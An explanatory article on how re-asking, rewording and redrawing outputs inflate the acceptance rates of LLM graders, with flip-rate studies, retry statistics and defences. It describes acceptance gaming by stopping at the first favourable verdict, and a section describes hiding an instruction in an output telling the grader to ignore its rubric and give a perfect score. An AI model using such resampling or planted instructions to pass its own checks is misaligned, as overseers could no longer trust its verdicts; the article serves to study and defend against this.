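# Repeated and reworded queries to LLM graders: how they inflate acceptance, and the defences

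## Acceptance gates and the three ways to try again

An LLM grader, also called an autograder or LLM judge, is a large language model that scores another system's output or gives a verdict on it. Developers use graders to decide whether an answer is correct, an example is good enough to train on, a code change may go ahead, or some data support a research claim. When the grader's score or verdict determines whether an output goes through, the grader is part of an acceptance gate, a rule that lets an output through if the verdict is "pass" or the score reaches a threshold.

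Graders do not always give the same verdict on the same output, and their verdicts also change with the wording of their instructions. Someone who is allowed to try again can therefore get an output accepted that a single fair trial would probably have rejected. Adversarial resampling means making repeated attempts at a gate and stopping at the first favourable verdict. An attempt is one complete trial that ends in acceptance, rejection or an error. Adversarial resampling is a form of acceptance gaming, which means raising the chance of acceptance without improving the output.

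People put up with inconsistent LLM graders because the alternatives are slow or brittle. *LLM judges on trial*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that human grading is expensive and time-consuming, and the number of evaluations keeps growing. Simple programs can't take over the work either. *LLM as a Judge*, a guide to the testing tool Promptfoo, gives the example of a customer asking how to reset a password. A correct answer could take thousands of forms, and a program that compares the text with one reference answer would fail nearly all of them.

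### One submission, step by step

Suppose a company wants to check its support assistant's answer to the question "How do I cancel my subscription?" In Promptfoo's version of this example, someone first writes a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer. Here, the answer must mention the account settings, the cancellation button and the confirmation step, and must not invent a refund policy or a phone number. The software then copies the question, answer and rubric into a template and sends the resulting text, called the grader's prompt, to the grading model.

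The grading model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number for every possible next token, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities and draws one token. Temperature controls how random this draw is. If token *i* has the number *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). Suppose the next token must be "true" or "false", and the number for "true" is higher by 0.4. The grader then writes "true" about 60% of the time at temperature 1 and about 69% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest number, which removes this draw, though verdicts can still vary for other reasons. The seed is the number that starts the random generator behind the draws, so a second run with the same seed can repeat them. Some graders don't offer these controls; the GPT-5 series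 of reasoning models, for example, ignores the temperature setting, according to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*.

The reply should be a small structured record with a reason, a score between 0 and 1, and a pass field that holds "true" or "false". A parser, which is ordinary code, reads the record. In *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write business software, the parser strips stray formatting, reads the score and clips it to the allowed range. If it can't read the reply, it leaves that check out of the total. Promptfoo's software treats an unreadable reply as a failure. This difference can decide whether an output is accepted. An output that would pass seven of ten equally weighted checks scores 70%, but it scores 78% if the parser skips one of the three checks it would have failed.

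The threshold comes last, and in Promptfoo's tool it is optional. If the operator sets one, the grader's reply must contain both a pass and a score that meets the threshold. Otherwise the pass field alone decides, so a reply with "pass" and a score of 0 is accepted. If the pass field is also missing, any score above zero is enough, so a partly correct answer with a score of 0.3 passes. Two gates with the same model and rubric can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same reply.

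Some gates use the grader's probability for a verdict instead of sampling one. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a study of graders used in training, the gate accepts an answer if the grader assigns "Yes" a probability above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the gate stricter, while changing the prompt did not give the same control.

### Two kinds of error

A gate makes a false acceptance when it accepts an output that does not meet the standard it is meant to enforce, and a false rejection when it rejects an output that meets that standard.

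In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), for example, a verifier checked 229 finished pieces of work by AI agents on retail tasks, and the benchmark's answer key showed which were right. The verifier accepted 54 of the 137 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 39%, and rejected 16 of the 92 right ones, a false rejection rate of 17%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the overall probability of a false acceptance as Pr(*W*) × Pr(*V* | *W*), where *W* means that the work is wrong and *V* that the verifier accepts it. With the retail counts this is 0.60 × 0.39, or about 24% of everything submitted. Of the 130 pieces of work the verifier accepted, 42% were wrong. Someone who relies on accepted work cares about this last figure, which depends on the quality of the submissions as well as on the verifier.

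For the same reason, a high acceptance rate is poor evidence of quality. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier's discrimination as *J* = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, where ρ₀ is the false acceptance rate and ρ₁ is the false rejection rate. If a share *Q* of the outputs is valid, the verifier accepts a share ρ₀ + *JQ*. The retail verifier has a *J* of about 0.43, so by this formula it would accept 57% of outputs when only 40% were valid. If *J* falls to zero, the verifier accepts valid and invalid outputs equally often, so its verdict carries no information about validity.

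These rates are averages over many outputs. A grader may reject one bad answer every time and pass another on one run in three. Outputs that the same grader sometimes passes and sometimes fails are borderline items, and these are the ones worth a second attempt.

### Three gates in use

A software team can include a grader in the automatic checks that run on each proposed code change. Promptfoo supplies a GitHub configuration that starts the evaluation whenever a developer opens a pull request (a request to merge new code into a project). It recommends a plain pass or fail for this purpose and graded scores for trend charts. A grader can also filter what reaches human reviewers. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes several LLM judges that screen out false alarms among the failures of automatically generated tests. On 600 such failures, the judges' most confident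 "false alarm" verdicts were right more than 98% of the time, and the screening cut the reviewers' workload by about 70%.

Gates also filter training data. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) discusses CleanVul, a collection of security fixes. A language model picked out the code changes that repaired security flaws, and the researchers used the selection to train programs that detect such flaws. In reinforcement learning, the gate operates during training. The model receives a reward for each accepted answer, so a false acceptance rewards it for a mistake.

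In a safety evaluation, a grader usually judges each response, for example as harmful or safe, and a rule then compares the share of safe responses with a threshold. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, required a safety pass rate of at least 95% before a new version of a marketing assistant could go ahead. (Fixed rules made that decision; Maiorano used an LLM judge only to cross-check a sample of 60 cases.) Graders can also fail to give a verdict on harmful material. *RSI Arena* (2026) scored nine benchmarks with LLM judges, but had to use a different judge for two safety benchmarks, StrongREJECT and FORTRESS, because the usual one refused to grade some harmful responses. That was a good reason to change the grader, but a team could make the same change because it disliked its results.

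### Re-asking, rewording and redrawing

After a rejection there are three things a person or a program can do.

| | What changes | What stays fixed | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-asking | Nothing except chance | The output and the whole grader | Anyone who may submit again, or an automatic retry rule |
| Rewording | The grader's instructions, settings or model | The output | The operator of the gate |
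| Redrawing | The output | The task and the grader | The author of the output, or an automatic loop |

Re-asking often takes one click. GitHub lets anyone with write access to a project re-run its checks on the same version of the code, up to 50 times and within 30 days of the first run. If the code is itself a language-model application, however, a re-run makes the application answer the test questions again, and the grader judges the new answers. Pure re-asking, where the grader judges the same answer again, requires a stored answer. Promptfoo's tool has a setting for this that passes fixed text straight to the grader.

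Rewording requires access to the grader's configuration, which the author of an output often lacks. In much research, however, the author also operates the grader. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) considers a researcher who uses a language model to label data and varies the model's configuration, but not the data, until the labels support the desired conclusion. The two test tasks contained no real effect, so any success was a false positive. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that deliberately choosing the model and prompt can make almost anything look statistically significant.

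Operators do have to revise their rubrics, though, and Promptfoo recommends that they collect 30 to 50 examples, have people label them, refine the wording until the grader agrees with the labels more than 90% of the time, and then test it on examples not used in the tuning. This rewording is meant to bring the grader into agreement with human labels, and it becomes gaming when the aim is to get one particular output to pass.

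Redrawing is harder to judge, because the new output may really be better. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a service in which an agent (a language model that works through a task with tools) produces a file and a separate grader checks it against a rubric. If the verdict is "needs revision", the agent receives the grader's explanation and tries again. The loop allows three rounds by default and at most 20. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a simpler version called retry-until-accept, in which the program discards each rejected candidate and generates a new one until one passes the checks.

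Feedback doesn't guarantee improvement either. Wu and colleagues describe how a feedback loop can make a plan worse. The verifier wrongly rejects a valid plan, the repair breaks it, and the verifier then wrongly accepts the broken plan. In some of their runs, a repair damaged a valid plan close to 94% of the time.

### Gaming without bad intent

Developers can try again without intending to cheat. They have long known that automatic checks sometimes fail because of a network fault or an unreliable test, so they run the check again. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) studied the records of 1,960 open-source Java projects and found 52,610 builds (complete runs of a project's checks) that someone had re-run with the code unchanged, excluding re-runs that only followed a security approval. In 67.73% of these builds, at least one check both failed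 and succeeded. More than 10,000 builds needed at least two re-runs before any result changed, and the most extreme cases took 20. *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures* (2025) reports that a quarter of the failures in 80 projects at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, proved unreliable when developers re-ran them.

These were ordinary software checks without LLM graders, so the figures don't measure how often a grader changes its verdict, but they do show that re-running failed checks is common. This is reasonable when a check often fails good code, because running it again corrects false rejections. But people re-run only the failures, so lucky passes stand and deserved failures also get another chance to pass. If the check includes an LLM grader, a developer who re-runs it until it passes is following the same stopping rule as someone who is trying to beat the grader.

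An agent can follow that rule unsupervised. In Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, the user can state a goal, and after each turn a second model judges whether the agent has met it. "Not yet met" starts another turn, and the first "met" ends the work. The second model can also end the work by judging the goal impossible. It runs no commands and opens no files, so it judges only what the agent has shown in the conversation. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) advises users to limit the number of turns, for example with "stop after 5 tries", and to choose goals that a program can measure, such as the number of tests passed. A measurable goal helps because measuring unchanged code again should give the same result, whereas a model's opinion may change.

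Researchers can do this too. In the opinion paper *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) compare repeatedly adjusting prompts to p-hacking, the practice of trying different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. They argue that a researcher may do this without noticing, since each small change can look like an ordinary correction.

### Instructions planted in the output

An author can also fool a grader without repetition by hiding a message to it in the output, such as a comment in a support answer with instructions to ignore the grader's own instructions and return a perfect score. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the grader follows the message, a bad answer passes on the first attempt and may pass every time. Adversarial resampling doesn't need a hidden message. The output can be entirely plain, because the author relies on variation in the grader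 or in the outputs.

Planted instructions need different defences, because a fixed seed or a cap on attempts would do little against a message that works the first time. Promptfoo advises operators to mark the output as untrusted text in the grader's prompt, to force the grader's reply into a strict format, and to add a separate check that fails any output containing instructions to the grader. It also warns that the markers around the output are not a security boundary. An author can also combine the two methods by trying new versions of the hidden message until one gets through. Promptfoo's separate check is itself an LLM grader, so its verdict may also vary between attempts.

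## Why the same request gets different verdicts

Re-asking works only if the grader sometimes passes an output it has just rejected. At any temperature above 0, random token sampling alone can produce different verdicts on the same request.

Verdicts on the same request differ more often when the model's numbers for the possible tokens are closer together. Suppose the reply is a single token, "pass" or "fail", and the temperature is 1. If the number for "fail" is higher by 4, the grader writes "fail" about 98% of the time, and two runs disagree in about 3.5% of cases. If the difference is only 0.4, as in the earlier example of a true-or-false verdict, two runs disagree in 48% of cases. In general, if the probability of a pass is *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half.

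Most graders write a reason before the verdict, so chance can affect the result at more points. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so one different word near the start can change everything after it. Suppose that, when grading the support answer about cancelling a subscription, the grader begins its reason with "The answer covers the main steps" in half of the runs and then passes the answer 90% of the time. In the other half, it begins with "The answer leaves out" and then passes the answer 10% of the time. The overall probability of a pass is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, even though the verdict is fairly predictable once the reason has begun.

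A lower temperature reduces this variation. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), an LLM judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The judge's average scores still ranked the responses in much the same order at every temperature, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 with their true levels, but a stable average doesn't help a gate that uses only one score. Models' decisions to refuse unsafe requests also vary more at higher temperatures. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the average flip rate for these decisions rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at 1.0.

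### Rounding, batching and routing at temperature zero

At temperature 0 the model makes no random draw, so its reply to the same request changes only if the numbers it computes change. They can change slightly because a processor stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds at each step, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice, but it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it rounds 100.8 up.

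On a commercial service, the order of the additions can depend on other customers' requests. The server processes requests that arrive at about the same time together, in a batch. Its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, may split up the same sum differently depending on the batch's size. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference is enough to change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply can then diverge as it does after a random draw.

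Expert routing is another possible cause. Some large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks. If the routing also depends on what else is in the batch, the same token may pass through different networks on different runs. Providers also spread requests over several generations of hardware, which may not round numbers the same way.

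Batching can change a model's output at temperature 0. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, call this settled knowledge and credit Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with tracing the effect to the kernels. Showing that batching causes the flips on a particular commercial service is much harder, because customers can't see the batches, the routing or the hardware. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, treats all three as hypotheses and isolates none of them. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, says only that rounding and batching probably cause the flips that remain at temperature 0.

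Zhu and Zhang tested the effect of load on a server they controlled. They sent the same 100 ranking requests several times to an open model running with batch-invariant kernels, which are meant to give the same result whatever the batch size. Two passes gave different rankings 1.28% of the time when the server had no other work, and 10.75% of the time when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. These figures leave out malformed replies. Counting those as disagreements raises the rates to 7.2% and 17.0%.

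Load alone can therefore produce about as much disagreement as Zhu and Zhang found on commercial services, though this doesn't prove that load is the cause there. The special kernels did not fully fix the problem, since some rankings changed even on the quiet server. The test covered only one model and one server set-up.

### Verdicts with and without temperature control

Some evaluation software never sets the grader's temperature. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source program for safety evaluations from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Aisev calls its grader without a temperature or a seed, so the provider applies its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, items near the boundary flipped between pass and fail, and disagreement on a single item reached about 50%. A team that ran the evaluation only once would not see that another run might reverse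 the verdict.

Tamba then compared several settings in 690 calls to models of three tiers from two providers. Temperature 0 reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Even when the software could choose only the highest-ranked token, the verdict changed on one or two of seven borderline items. Seven items are too few to estimate how common such flips are in a whole evaluation, but they show that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee a repeatable verdict.

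Yagubyan tested more items and repeated each one more often. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions and named the better one or declared a tie. Each model judged each pair 50 times at temperature 1.0. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same question. The medians were much lower, at 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. But each model also had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%, and the worst reached 56%. (A rate above 50% is possible because there were three verdicts to choose from.)

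The average would probably be lower in everyday use, because Yagubyan deliberately chose answers that were close in quality. The models' own scores for them averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The trials were not exact repeats either, since the software shuffled the order of the two answers. A grader that always chose whichever answer came first would look like a coin toss in this test, even if nothing about it were random. This is a real concern, as GPT-4o-mini did tend to favour the first answer. (A reworded prompt also changed some of the majority verdicts.)

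At temperature 0, with ten trials per question, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on seven of the 29 questions, and on one of them its verdicts split evenly. The test's description suggests that the order of the answers still varied, so order may also explain some of these flips.

Ayyagari avoided this problem by storing every answer and keeping the order fixed, so the experiment was pure re-asking. Four judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) ran at temperature 0 on Google's cloud platform. They compared answers from ten models with a reference answer, using 500 prompts from a benchmark called Arena-Hard and 805 from another called AlpacaEval 2. This gave 5,000 comparisons on the first benchmark and 8,050 on the second, and each judge made every comparison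 ten times. (Sonnet 4.6 did not finish AlpacaEval 2.)

Some judges were much less consistent than others. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on only 0.13% of comparisons, while the rate was 3.57% for Sonnet 4.6, 4.94% for Gemini and 5.16% for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of all, 9.71%, on AlpacaEval 2. Ayyagari did not prevent the platform from returning stored replies to repeated requests, so the true rates may be higher. If the platform did this more often for some judges than others, that could also explain part of the difference between them.

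These flips had little effect on Gemini's overall ranking of the ten models. Its top one, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs, although two models lower down sometimes changed places. The noisier judges' rankings changed more. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs, but no judge moved a model from beating the reference to losing against it. Most individual flips cancel out in a ranking because it averages hundreds of verdicts, whereas an acceptance gate usually acts on one verdict about one output, so a single flip can decide the result.

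Verdicts could also flip because a provider changes its service from one day to the next. To test this, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests, each for a model to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem, and sent them again the next day. Their preregistered threshold was at least 99 identical rankings, but only 78 were identical. The repeated requests matched the originals byte for byte, and the information the service reported about itself had not changed.

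Results varied about as much within a day as between days. When Zhu and Zhang repeated the requests five times on each of two days, the median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Over five further days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. Median same-day agreement across four providers ranged from 74% to 88%, so switching provider did not solve the problem. Someone who re-asks therefore need not wait for an update, because the ranking may change within the same afternoon.

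### What each study counts as a flip

The headline figures from these studies are not directly comparable, because each study measures disagreement in its own way.

| Study | What the grader returns | How the study measures disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamba | Pass or fail | Disagreement on one item over 20 runs | Up to about 50%, at temperature 1.0 |
| Yagubyan | The better of two answers, or a tie | Share of verdicts that differ from the most common one | 13.6% on average, at temperature 1.0 |
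| Ayyagari | The better of two answers, or a tie | Share of pairs of runs with different verdicts | 0.13% to 9.71% on average, at temperature 0 |
| Zhu and Zhang | A ranking of ten solutions | Share of next-day replays with any change in the ranking | 22% |

If a grader passes an output in seven of ten runs and fails it in three, Yagubyan's flip rate is 30%, because three of the ten verdicts differ from the majority. Ayyagari's is 47%, because ten runs form 45 pairs and the two verdicts differ in 21 of them. With nine passes and one fail, the rates are 10% and 20%. For the same verdicts, Ayyagari's measure is always at least as high as Yagubyan's and can be twice as high. Yagubyan's average of 13.6% would therefore be between 13.6% and about 27% on Ayyagari's measure. This means the gap between the two studies is larger than their reported rates suggest. The higher temperature, the closely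 matched answers and the shuffled order probably account for much of it.

Zhu and Zhang's 22% looks large because their test was strict. A ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairwise comparisons, and a change in any one of them counts as a failure. In half of the 22 changed rankings, the only change was two neighbours swapping places. The top solution stayed the same in 95 of the 100 replays, and only 1.4% of the individual comparisons changed. The same data could support a disagreement rate of 22%, 5% or 1.4%. Zhu and Zhang had ruled out the milder measures in advance, so they could not switch to one after seeing the results.

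None of these figures is a false acceptance rate. A flip shows that two verdicts differ, but not which is right, and a grader can also be wrong in the same way every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was very consistent, but Ayyagari did not check the judges against human opinion, so its accuracy is unknown. Only Tamba studied pass/fail verdicts. The other studies used comparisons and rankings, so their rates may not carry over to an acceptance gate.

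### Why flips gather in borderline items

In Ayyagari's results for Gemini on Arena-Hard, the changes of verdict were all in 12.5% of the comparisons. In those, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, which gives an average flip rate of 4.94% across all comparisons. In the other 87.5%, Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times.

Only 26% of Gemini's unstable comparisons had a single dissenting verdict in ten runs, and half had a split of seven to three or closer. The other judges' runs were about as divided on the comparisons where their verdicts changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on only about 19 of the 5,000 comparisons, but on those 19, any two runs disagreed 34% of the time on average. A more consistent grader therefore seems to have fewer borderline items, but each is nearly as unpredictable. Instability was also uneven across Yagubyan's questions. The 14 steadier ones had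 an average flip rate of 2.9%, and the other 15 averaged 23.6%.

This concentration is to be expected, because a small rounding difference can change the verdict only if the numbers for the two options are almost equal. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which tested language models as safety judges, gives this explanation for the votes that changed at temperature 0. It adds that such a change may not be a fault, since the judge may rate the two responses as about equally safe. That is reasonable when comparing two responses, but a gate has to accept or reject, so in a near tie a tiny difference decides the outcome.

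In an earlier experiment by Zhu and Zhang, a model read partial solutions to arithmetic problems and estimated the probability that each would end in the right answer. When the researchers repeated the requests in the same session, the median change in the estimates was 0.0067, well within the limit of 0.03 that they had set in advance. But when they used the estimates to rank the four solutions to each problem, the median correlation between the original and repeated rankings was only 0.40, far below the required 0.90.

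The rankings changed so much because many of the solutions were nearly tied. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, and the smallest gap between two estimates was typically about 0.0000000003. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their choice of problems created these near ties and that other graders may do much better on clearer cases. A gate's verdict can change in the same way when an output usually scores close to the threshold. Yagubyan estimated that a single score on a ten-point scale has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, so an output that usually scores 7.5 could easily pass a threshold of 8 on one run.

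An output can be a difficult case for the grader even when it is plainly wrong. In a separate test, Zhu and Zhang asked a model to rank one correct solution among nine with errors of known size. When the error was between 0.1% and 1% of the right value, the model put the correct solution ahead in 79% of comparisons. But when an off-by-one mistake made the result wrong by at least 100%, it did so in only a third of 36 comparisons. The kind of mistake mattered more than its size, so an author hoping for a lucky pass doesn't necessarily need an output that is nearly right.

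Missing information can make a grader less consistent too. Ayyagari also used MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-part conversations, and showed the judges each part on its own. Some second parts, such as a request to revise the previous answer, made little sense without the first. The judges' scores varied about twice as much from run to run for the second parts as for the first. An operator can reduce this instability by giving the grader everything it needs to judge the output.

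Repeated runs can identify many borderline items, but they miss some. If a grader passes a particular output on 5% of runs, ten runs will all end in rejection about 60% of the time. Ayyagari points out that the share of items with mixed verdicts can only grow with more runs. An output rejected ten times in a row may therefore still have a 5% chance of passing on the next run.

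## Asking again until the grader says yes

An author who can keep submitting the same output needs the grader to pass it only once. Suppose each attempt passes with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* attempts are rejected is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A bad output with *p* = 0.1 has a 10% chance of acceptance after one attempt, 41% after five and 88% after twenty. Seven attempts make acceptance more likely than not. An author who stops at the first pass has the same chance of success as one who collects all twenty verdicts and shows only the best, but needs about nine attempts on average instead of twenty.

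Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, use the same calculation for a good purpose. They ask a model the same question many times, in separate sessions, so that at least one answer is likely to be right. A judge then picks out the answers that look correct. The results of 10,000 trial runs matched the formula, but the judge was simulated by software that flipped the correct labels at random with a probability of 0.25, which made its errors independent by design. The match confirms the algebra but doesn't show that a real grader's errors are independent.

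### The best of several scores

Repeated attempts also raise the best score. Suppose an output should score 6.3 out of 10, the threshold is 7, and the grader's scores are normally distributed around 6.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.77 points, above the mean, so the best of ten runs averages 7.07.

| Runs | Average best score | Chance that at least one run reaches 7 |
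|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.30 | 8% |
| 5 | 6.88 | 34% |
| 10 | 7.07 | 57% |
| 20 | 7.23 | 81% |
| 100 | 7.55 | over 99% |

The best score rises more and more slowly, and going from 10 runs to 100 adds less than half a point. An output worth 5 would need a score four standard deviations above its mean, and even 1,000 runs would give it only about a 3% chance. The normal distribution is an approximation, since real scores are often whole numbers and can't go above 10. But the assumed spread is realistic. If the ±1.2-point margin Yagubyan estimated for a single score is a 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 0.6.

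### When outputs have different pass rates

The formula works for a single output with a known *p*, but it can be badly wrong if someone substitutes the average pass rate of many outputs.

Suppose a grader passes 5% of bad outputs on the first attempt. Every bad output might have a 5% chance of passing, or one eighth of them might have a 40% chance while the grader always rejects the rest (0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05). Testing each output once can't distinguish these cases, but repeated attempts affect them very differently.

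| Attempts on each bad output | Accepted if all have a 5% chance | Accepted if one eighth have a 40% chance and the rest have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 12.4% |
| 20 | 64% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 12.5% |

In the uneven case, the total levels off at 12.5% because re-asking works only on the borderline outputs. Most of those pass within five attempts, so an output that has failed five times is almost certainly one that the grader always rejects, and its chance of passing on the sixth attempt is only 0.4%. But the low total does not protect against an author who already has a borderline output, which has a 40% chance of passing on each attempt and a 92% chance of passing at least once in five.

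The general formula is 1 − E[(1 − *p*)ⁿ], where E is the average over all outputs. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives it for repeated attempts at solving problems. If pass rates differ and there is more than one attempt, the result is always lower than the simple formula gives for the average pass rate. It can also keep rising slowly without levelling off, which *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes to problems with success rates close to zero. The chance that any one problem remains unsolved falls exponentially with more attempts, but if there are enough of these very hard problems, the average falls much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts.

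Real graders' verdicts are closer to the uneven case. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) reports 52,500 verdicts from seven open models, which judged whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each answer ten times under each of three prompts. On the half of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93. If the correlation is ρ, *n* verdicts carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten verdicts were therefore equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and no number of repeated verdicts would be equivalent to two.

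Zhang and Martinez propose a model in which each answer has its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a distribution over values between 0 and 1). If bad outputs passed 5% of the time on average, the model would predict that twenty attempts get about 17% of them accepted when the correlation between verdicts on the same output is 0.50, and about 6% when it is 0.93. The simple formula, which gives every bad output the same pass rate, predicts 64%. Assuming a single pass rate also leads to poor estimates of error rates. When Zhang and Martinez did so for wrong answers, their 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate missed the true value in all 42 settings.

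The seven graders were fairly small and ran at a temperature of 0.7, so the exact correlations may not apply to large commercial models. The overall pattern does match Ayyagari's results, where flips were concentrated in a small share of the comparisons. An operator also can't find the borderline items just by asking the grader which ones are difficult. In Zhang and Martinez's study, the models' difficulty ratings explained at most 35% of the extra variation, and usually much less.

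Asking again can't help an output whose pass rate is exactly zero, so its author would have to change the output or get the grader changed. But a low pass rate is easily mistaken for zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that if no recorded attempt succeeded, the standard estimate of the chance of at least one success and its standard error are both zero, so the estimate looks certain even after only a few attempts.

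### Any pass, majority or all pass

A gate that collects several verdicts on the same output needs a rule for combining them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model check each piece of mathematical reasoning three times and reported the results under rules requiring at least one pass, a majority of passes or three passes.

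The choice of rule strongly affects both kinds of error. Suppose a grader passes each bad output 10% of the time and rejects each good one 20% of the time, and its verdicts are independent.

| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 10% | 20% |
| Any pass in three | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three pass | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Under the any-pass rule, a good output is rejected only if all three verdicts are wrong, so the false rejection rate is 0.2³. Under the all-pass rule, a bad output is accepted only if all three are wrong, so the false acceptance rate is 0.1³. Each rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) explains that evaluations of AI agents use the same two rules: pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them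 do.

If authors may re-ask freely, the gate follows the any-pass rule even if its documentation describes a single verdict. Re-asking makes both good and bad outputs more likely to be accepted. *Protocol Integration of Physical Layer Deception into EAP-TEAP Wi-Fi Authentication* (2026) describes the same trade-off in network security, with more retries raising both the legitimate user's chance of getting in and the intruder's.

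A majority vote reduces both errors in this example because each verdict is right more often than not. But if a particular bad output passes 60% of the time, a majority of three passes it 65% of the time. Voting also helps less when pass rates are uneven. If all bad outputs have a 5% pass rate, a majority of three accepts only 0.7% of them. If one eighth have a 40% pass rate and the rest have none, it still accepts 4.4%, hardly better than a single verdict. (Panels of different graders, a later subject, are partly an attempt to solve this problem.)

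### One-sided retry rules

A retry rule is one-sided if it repeats a query after a rejection or an error but never after an acceptance. Drug manufacturers have used such rules in laboratory tests. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes firms that repeated a test until it passed and then disregarded the failures without scientific justification. It calls this practice "testing into compliance".

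The FDA allows retesting, but asks firms to set the maximum number of retests in advance, keep to it whatever the results, and report every result. In one of its examples, a product must contain 90% to 110% of the stated amount of its active ingredient. The first test gives 89.5%, and seven retests give between 98.8% and 99.1%. The firm might still release the batch after a full investigation, because the eight results suggest that the first was unrepresentative. A one-sided rule would have stopped at the first retest and dropped the 89.5%.

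*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a one-sided rule for language models. One model, the prover, defends its answer to a multiple-choice question, and another, the verifier, challenges it. If the verifier accepts the answer and the prover has not changed it, the process ends and the system marks the answer as high-confidence. Otherwise the prover gets a summary of the failure and starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If every attempt fails, the system takes a majority vote over the final answers and doesn't mark the result as high-confidence.

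With up to six attempts, the system marked 75% of 198 graduate-level science questions as high-confidence, and 97.3% of those answers were right. A version without retries marked 57%, with the same accuracy. The two versions used different verifiers, so this comparison does not show that the retries were harmless. The prover was also right on about 93% of all the questions, so there were few wrong answers to accept. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that, for newly generated answers under a fixed check, retries can increase the number of false acceptances while the error rate among accepted answers stays stable. Sedoc and colleagues also consider restarting the process until the verifier accepts. They call an answer chosen this way "cherry-picked" and warn that its verdict would overstate the answer's reliability.

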